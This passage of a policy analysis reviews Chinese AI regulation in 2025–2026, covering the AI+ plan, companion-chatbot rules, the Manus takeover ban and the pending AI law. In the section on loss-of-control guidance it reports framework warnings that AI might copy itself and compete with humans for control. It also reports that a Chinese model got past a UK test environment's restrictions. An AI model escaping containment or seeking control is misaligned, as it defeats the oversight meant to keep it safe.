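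Carnegie's most prominent example is a Politburo study session on 25 April 2025, the first on AI since 2018. Xi Jinping told the party's top leaders that AI brought "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for faster work on laws and for systems to monitor the technology, warn of risks and respond to emergencies. These remarks take up one paragraph of the official summary, which CSET translated as *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). Most of the rest concerns research, chips, software, data and the use of AI in industry.

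Specialists disagreed about how much the paragraph meant. In DigiChina's *Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI* (2025), Singer called it Xi's most direct acknowledgment of AI safety concerns so far and expected regulation to follow soon. Toner was struck by how little the message had changed since 2018, and noted that the summary mentions neither large language models nor human-level AI. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, observed that Chinese leaders had never before called the risks "unprecedented", but concluded that the speech "amplifies rather than redirects" existing policy. Their reading is the safest because Xi named no specific danger.

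In December 2024, before R1 came out, DeepSeek and sixteen other companies signed safety commitments of their own, according to *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025). They promised to test their models for severe threats, to be open about what their models can and cannot do, and to set up internal safety teams. Singer and Sheehan mention only sixteen companies, probably because they leave out Zhipu, which had already signed an international version at a summit in Seoul.

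The Seoul signatories agreed to define dangerous capabilities in advance and say what they would do if a model reached them. The Chinese commitments are weaker on this important point and focus more on data security and open-source models. Singer suggests that Beijing may have considered such red lines too restrictive while it was trying to revive the economy. Even so, the commitments could foreshadow regulation. The industry alliance behind them, which the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology guides, had produced an earlier pledge whose recommendations later contributed to the rules on algorithms and deepfakes.

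The China AI Safety and Development Association also grew out of years of preparation, which Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) describe in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*. In a speech at the United Nations in September 2024, the scientist Zeng Yi showed a slide about a similar network. In February 2025, the association's founders, many of them at Tsinghua University in Beijing, presented it as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. It links existing institutions and mainly represents China abroad. Unlike the British and American institutes, it does not appear set up to test models itself. Singer and colleagues believe its claim to have government support, but they suspect that the government mostly wanted a seat in international discussions. In mid-2025, Chinese developers therefore faced almost no new limits on frontier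 safety grounds.

### Which driver matters more

Before 2025, Singer and Sheehan could infer their rule from only two turning points, the tightening in 2020 and the loosening in late 2022. Confidence and growth both fell in late 2022, so either could explain the loosening. The 2020 tightening slightly favors confidence as the explanation, but the party was also preparing for its centenary and starting a campaign against inequality, either of which could have encouraged a crackdown.

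Confidence and economic growth pushed policy in opposite directions in 2025, so the period after R1 is the first real test of which matters more. If Beijing tightened control while growth remained poor, confidence would look like the stronger driver. Showing this would take strict final rules, not just one strict draft, because the CAC softened its April 2023 draft considerably.

If Beijing stayed lenient, the economy would seem to matter more, unless leaders were less confident than Singer and Sheehan assumed. The April session gives some reason to think they were, since Xi urged the Politburo to "face disparities head-on" and master advanced chips and basic software. Without an independent measure of confidence, anyone could defend the rule after the fact by claiming that leaders had felt weak. Tighter control after an economic recovery would fit Singer and Sheehan's closest thing to a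 prediction, but it would not show which driver mattered more, because both would again favor control.

Critics of the two-driver rule can also fairly object that control and development are separate aims rather than opposite ends of a scale, so Beijing could pursue more of both at once. The government was promoting AI+ while it drafted the labelling rules and digital IDs, and Xi asked for faster development and faster lawmaking in the same speech. Some control may even help development, if labels make people more willing to trust AI or travel limits keep valuable research in China. On this view, the two-driver rule is consistent with a year of many new regulations and many new subsidies but does not explain it.

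Singer and Sheehan could answer that the aims sometimes conflict, and that their drivers matter most in those cases. The draft duty to guarantee accurate output was one such case. A fair test would look at rules that force officials to choose between the aims, and exclude slogans, subsidies and easily met requirements such as labels. If the CAC raised the pass marks in its safety test or withdrew the exemption for research, it would gain control by placing a real burden on developers. If it relaxed the tests to get models to market sooner, it would give up some control for growth.

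## Policy since July 2025 and which expectations held

On 26 August 2025, less than six weeks after Singer and Sheehan called AI+ a policy meme, the State Council published a plan for it, available in English as CSET's *Opinions of the State Council on Deepening the Implementation* (2025). The plan covers science, industry, consumption, daily life, government and international cooperation. The State Council wants smart devices and AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user, to reach a "penetration rate" above 70 percent by 2027 and above 90 percent by 2030. The plan gives no method for measuring this rate. It counts AI-equipped phones and cars as smart devices, so people replacing their old phones could bring China much of the way to these targets.

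The plan also promises more public funding, long-term state capital and government purchases of AI products. Universities are to consider giving students course credit for contributing to open-source projects. Officials are to "optimize" security assessment and registration, which suggests lighter procedures.

Singer and Sheehan had complained that AI+ assigned no duties to the ministries. The plan only partly fixed this, since it put the NDRC in charge of coordination and directed everyone else to adapt the campaign to local conditions. Plans for single sectors gave more detail. The manufacturing plan, translated in CSET's *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, sets a goal of selecting 1,000 benchmark companies. The education plan, translated in CSET's *“AI + Education” Action Plan*, covers measures ranging from choosing sites for new schools to closer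 surveillance of classrooms.

In *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire*, Singer sees two ways the campaign could go wrong. Venture capital could run short while local governments waste money competing with one another, or AI could spread so quickly that graduates lose jobs faster than the state can respond.

### Money and growth

The state has put large amounts of money into AI. In October 2026 the financial news outlet Caixin reported that a national AI fund of 60 billion yuan had invested in a first group of projects, and that the state had finished placing 800 billion yuan of policy finance, with AI among several priorities. At a briefing on 31 July, the NDRC's spokesman Jiang Yi said that China's AI computing capacity at the end of June was 2.8 times the level a year earlier. Jiang also cited an estimate of 4 trillion yuan in new direct investment in computing networks between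 2026 and 2030, according to *AI法丨發改委:加快立法進程 應對AI衝擊經濟和就業*, a report in the Hong Kong newspaper 信報.

Some private investors returned as well. Zhipu listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 at a valuation of more than $6 billion. But a stock market listing helps established companies, so it doesn't show that funding for young startups has recovered from its fall in early 2025. Profits are also thin. War on the Rocks, an American website on security policy, describes a price war that began in 2024 and was still going in 2026, when DeepSeek announced a permanent 75 percent price cut for one of its models.

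The wider economy remained weak. Xinhua's *China's GDP expands 4.5 pct year on year in Q3* (2026) puts growth at 4.3 percent in the second quarter of 2026 and 4.5 percent in the third. The government's target for the year was 4.5 to 5 percent, its lowest in decades, according to AFP's *China's third-quarter growth narrowly beats forecasts*. Retail sales of goods rose only 1.1 percent in the first nine months, while high-tech manufacturing grew 14.3 percent and foreign trade 18.8 percent.

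*China's economy grows 4.5 percent, beating expectations*, in Hürriyet Daily News, attributes the growth to an AI-fuelled export boom that masks a long property crisis and gloomy consumers. This complicates the theory of two drivers, because AI is now helping to keep the economy going. Success in AI raises both confidence and growth, and strict rules on the industry would put more of that growth at risk.

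### Labels and companions

The labelling rules took effect on 1 September 2025, the same day as the national standard with the technical details (Singer and Sheehan, *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them*, 2026). Companies therefore knew from the start how to comply, unlike in 2023, when they waited months for the CAC's safety test. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) reports that enforcement of the country's AI rules intensified in 2026 because of the labelling requirements and new rules for particular sectors.

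The companion rules were a bigger step because they address addiction and other psychological harm, which earlier AI regulations had barely touched. The CAC published the draft at the end of December 2025. Complying with parts of it would have been expensive. Developers would have needed each user's separate consent to train models on that user's conversations, whereas existing standards let them use the data unless the user objected. If a user clearly raised self-harm, a human would have had to take over the conversation. The draft's definition could also have covered nearly every public chatbot, since most of them imitate human conversation and respond to emotion when prompted.

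Singer and Sheehan doubted that the CAC would go that far. They thought the consent requirement was especially likely to be softened, and they expected the agency to avoid imposing such strict duties on all chatbots because that would hurt China's competitiveness.

The expectations about scope held. The CAC and four other agencies issued the final AI companion rules on 10 April 2026, and the rules took effect on 15 July. According to Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* (2026), they cover services that imitate a person and sustain an emotional interaction. They exempt ordinary customer service, question-and-answer tools, work assistants and research tools.

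However, the final text is stricter about children in one respect. The draft let minors use companion services with a guardian's permission, but the final text forbids companies to offer them virtual partners or relatives at all. For all users, providers may not design a service to induce emotional dependence, and they must remind people to take a break after two hours. They must also carry out a safety assessment at launch, after major changes, and when they reach one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. App stores must check that a provider has filed this assessment before listing its app.

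Large companies responded to the rules by shutting down the personas that users had created. ByteDance did so in its assistant Doubao, and Alibaba in Qwen, when the rules took effect. Tencent had done so in Yuanbao two weeks earlier. Doubao had about 345 million monthly users in March 2026, and Qwen had about 166 million. Some people mourned personas modelled on dead relatives. ByteDance directed Doubao's users to Maoxiang, its separate companion app, where minors could still get around the age check by registering with an adult's ID or phone number.

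The rules imposed a real burden, mainly on companion products, and left general-purpose assistants alone. They also show that the government can pursue both control and development in the same kind of product. In August 2025 the State Council called for more companionship apps and praised AI's role in providing emotional comfort, and four months later the CAC was drafting limits on those apps.

### Guidance on losing control of AI

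China has dealt with catastrophic risks mostly through voluntary guidance for companies. The main document is the AI Safety Governance Framework, first released in September 2024 under the CAC's direction. According to AsiaOne's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), the first version said that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. The second version, released in September 2025, added that this could follow a sudden leap in intelligence and made preventing loss of control a governing principle.

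A third version of the safety framework followed on 14 September 2026. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng explains that it focuses more on agents, robots and open-source models. Wen calls it a benchmark that regulators may follow, although it is not mandatory.

Guidance of this kind can lead to binding rules. The 2025 framework listed dependence on humanlike AI products as a risk, and Singer and Sheehan write that the draft companion rules were a response to that concern. For loss of control, the closest step so far is a set of guidelines on AI agents that the CAC and other agencies issued in May 2026. Under these guidelines, which are more practical than the frameworks but still not binding, developers should get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and users should keep the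 final decision over what an agent does.

Xi also returned to the subject of control in January 2026, when he told officials that AI must not "spiral out of control", and again in July, when he said at a conference in Shanghai that it should "always remain under human control". The risk now extends beyond American models. In August 2026 Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got past the restrictions of a test environment run by the UK AI Security Institute, according to AsiaOne.

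### Researchers, founders and foreign buyers

Beijing tightened controls on the people who build AI much faster than on the models. In May 2026 Bloomberg Law reported, citing unnamed sources, that leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed official approval to travel abroad. Reports in early 2025 had described narrower limits, with the authorities advising leading researchers to avoid the United States and some DeepSeek employees giving up their passports. New rules on outbound investment, in force since 1 July 2026, also limit companies' ability to send technical staff abroad, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*.

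The review of Manus went further. Manus, which makes an AI agent that runs on Western models, closed its Chinese offices and moved to Singapore in July 2025. In December, the American company Meta announced that it would buy Manus for a reported $2 billion. Chinese authorities barred two Manus co-founders from leaving the country in March 2026 (The Next Web, *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus*, 2026). On 27 April, the NDRC prohibited the purchase in a one-line statement (quoted in Crellin, *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus*, 2026).

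Meta had said that the deal complied with the law, but the two companies separated. In August Manus told its users that it would operate independently again (China Daily, *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through*, 2026). Zhou (2026), in *The Meta-Manus deal*, thinks the ban on the deal was probably the first publicly reported ban on a foreign takeover in China's AI sector under the country's 2021 security review rules.

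The ban was binding and costly, and it applied to a company that had already left China. It did not concern chatbot output. Like the travel limits, it kept skills and technology within Beijing's reach, so it is equally weak evidence about leaders' confidence.

### The national AI law

The plan for a national AI law predates DeepSeek. The State Council's 2023 legislative plan listed a draft for submission to the legislature. The Carnegie Endowment paper says that the government then delayed the law as part of its push for development and adjusted existing rules step by step. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University similarly says in The Star that China does not want strict law to weaken companies' incentive to innovate.

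Officials became more insistent about AI legislation in 2026. In March the justice minister, He Rong, promised faster research on it. On 31 July Jiang Yi said that the NDRC would speed up the law while balancing development and safety, according to TMTPost's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程* (2026). On 3 November another NDRC official, Wang Ruomeng, promised to speed up "basic, comprehensive" legislation, along with laws on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) noted that China still had no national law devoted to AI.

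Wang's statement mostly repeated what Jiang had said in July. Three days later the legislature's standing committee ended a session in which it passed several laws, including ones on cross-border corruption and Antarctica, but none on AI. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports that the committee also ratified an agreement to found a World AI Cooperation Organization. Scholars at Zhejiang University had published a proposal for an AI law in October, but an official draft would be much better evidence that a law is near.

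### Who leads now

Singer and Sheehan left open which agency would lead in the Crossroads Era. By late 2026, the NDRC and the CAC had divided the work. The NDRC coordinates AI+, houses the office that blocked the Manus deal, and has begun to speak publicly in support of the national law. Earlier evidence of the NDRC's role was thin, mainly that it had co-signed regulations, but the State Council has now put its coordinating role in writing, at least for AI+.

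The CAC still leads on rules for AI services. It issued the companion rules and the guidelines on agents, and it continues to run registration. If one agency must be named where the paper names none, the NDRC is the better candidate because its responsibilities extend across the economy. But the CAC is still the regulator that AI companies deal with when they launch a chatbot.

This division also makes it harder to treat the NDRC as the agency for development and the CAC as the agency for control. The NDRC carried out one of the harshest interventions of 2026, while the CAC narrowed its companion rules to exclude general-purpose assistants.

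### Where the two drivers stand

The economy is roughly as Singer and Sheehan described it, weak at home despite strong exports. The government's confidence in Chinese AI is harder to judge. In July 2026 the NDRC's spokesman celebrated Chinese open models with a trillion parameters and more than 10 billion downloads worldwide, but in September the state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned that advanced American models could endanger China's critical infrastructure.

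Both statements fit the state of the technology. At the end of 2026, the best Chinese models were some months behind the best American ones. The gap was far smaller than in 2023, although Sheehan noted that American companies had regained some of their lead by mid-2026. Chinese leaders probably feel stronger than they did after ChatGPT's release but less triumphant than after R1's.

In February 2026, Singer and Sheehan wrote that China's rapid progress had "likely emboldened regulators somewhat", but not enough to burden companies with many new requirements. They also described a three-year trend toward simpler compliance, so R1 did not reverse the loosening that began in 2023. Singer told the New York Times that the party needs growth to maintain its legitimacy, so it wants to avoid AI rules that scare away investment. On that reading, the weak economy has held back a return to broad control.

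### The expectations scored

| Expectation | Source | Outcome by early December 2026 | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stronger economy may bring more control | Carnegie Endowment | Untested | Growth stayed weak, yet some controls tightened |
| AI+ is a slogan without a plan | Carnegie Endowment | True in July 2025, soon out of date | State Council plan of August 2025 and sector plans |
| Weak venture funding and scarce chips could limit the spread of AI | Carnegie Endowment | Mostly not borne out so far | State funds, listings and a large rise in computing capacity |
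| Frontier safety will gain weight | Carnegie Endowment | Held for guidance, not for binding rules | Frameworks of 2025 and 2026, guidelines on agents |
| A national AI law will come | Chinese government | Not yet | Repeated promises, no law |
| Regulation will stay lenient until AI causes clear harm | Zhang | Largely held for developers of general models | Simpler compliance, but early action on companions |

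The expectations about money and chips are the hardest to judge. Computing capacity measures what China has built, and neither Beijing's figures nor the AI+ targets show how much useful work AI is doing in factories and offices. In February 2026 the New York Times still described access to chips as the industry's dominant concern, although the Trump administration had eased limits on some Nvidia products. The shortage may have slowed the spread of AI without stopping it.

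Zhang expected policy to stay permissive until people were hurt. Regulation of autonomous driving fits that pattern. In March 2025 a crash killed three students in a Xiaomi car that was using its assisted-driving mode, and regulators then slowed approvals for autonomous driving systems that carmakers had expected to mass-produce. The companion rules fit less well. When the CAC drafted them, China had seen no scandal comparable to the American lawsuits over chatbots and suicide, and Chinese experts were citing those foreign cases. The CAC acted earlier than Zhang's account would suggest, in response to harm it had observed abroad.
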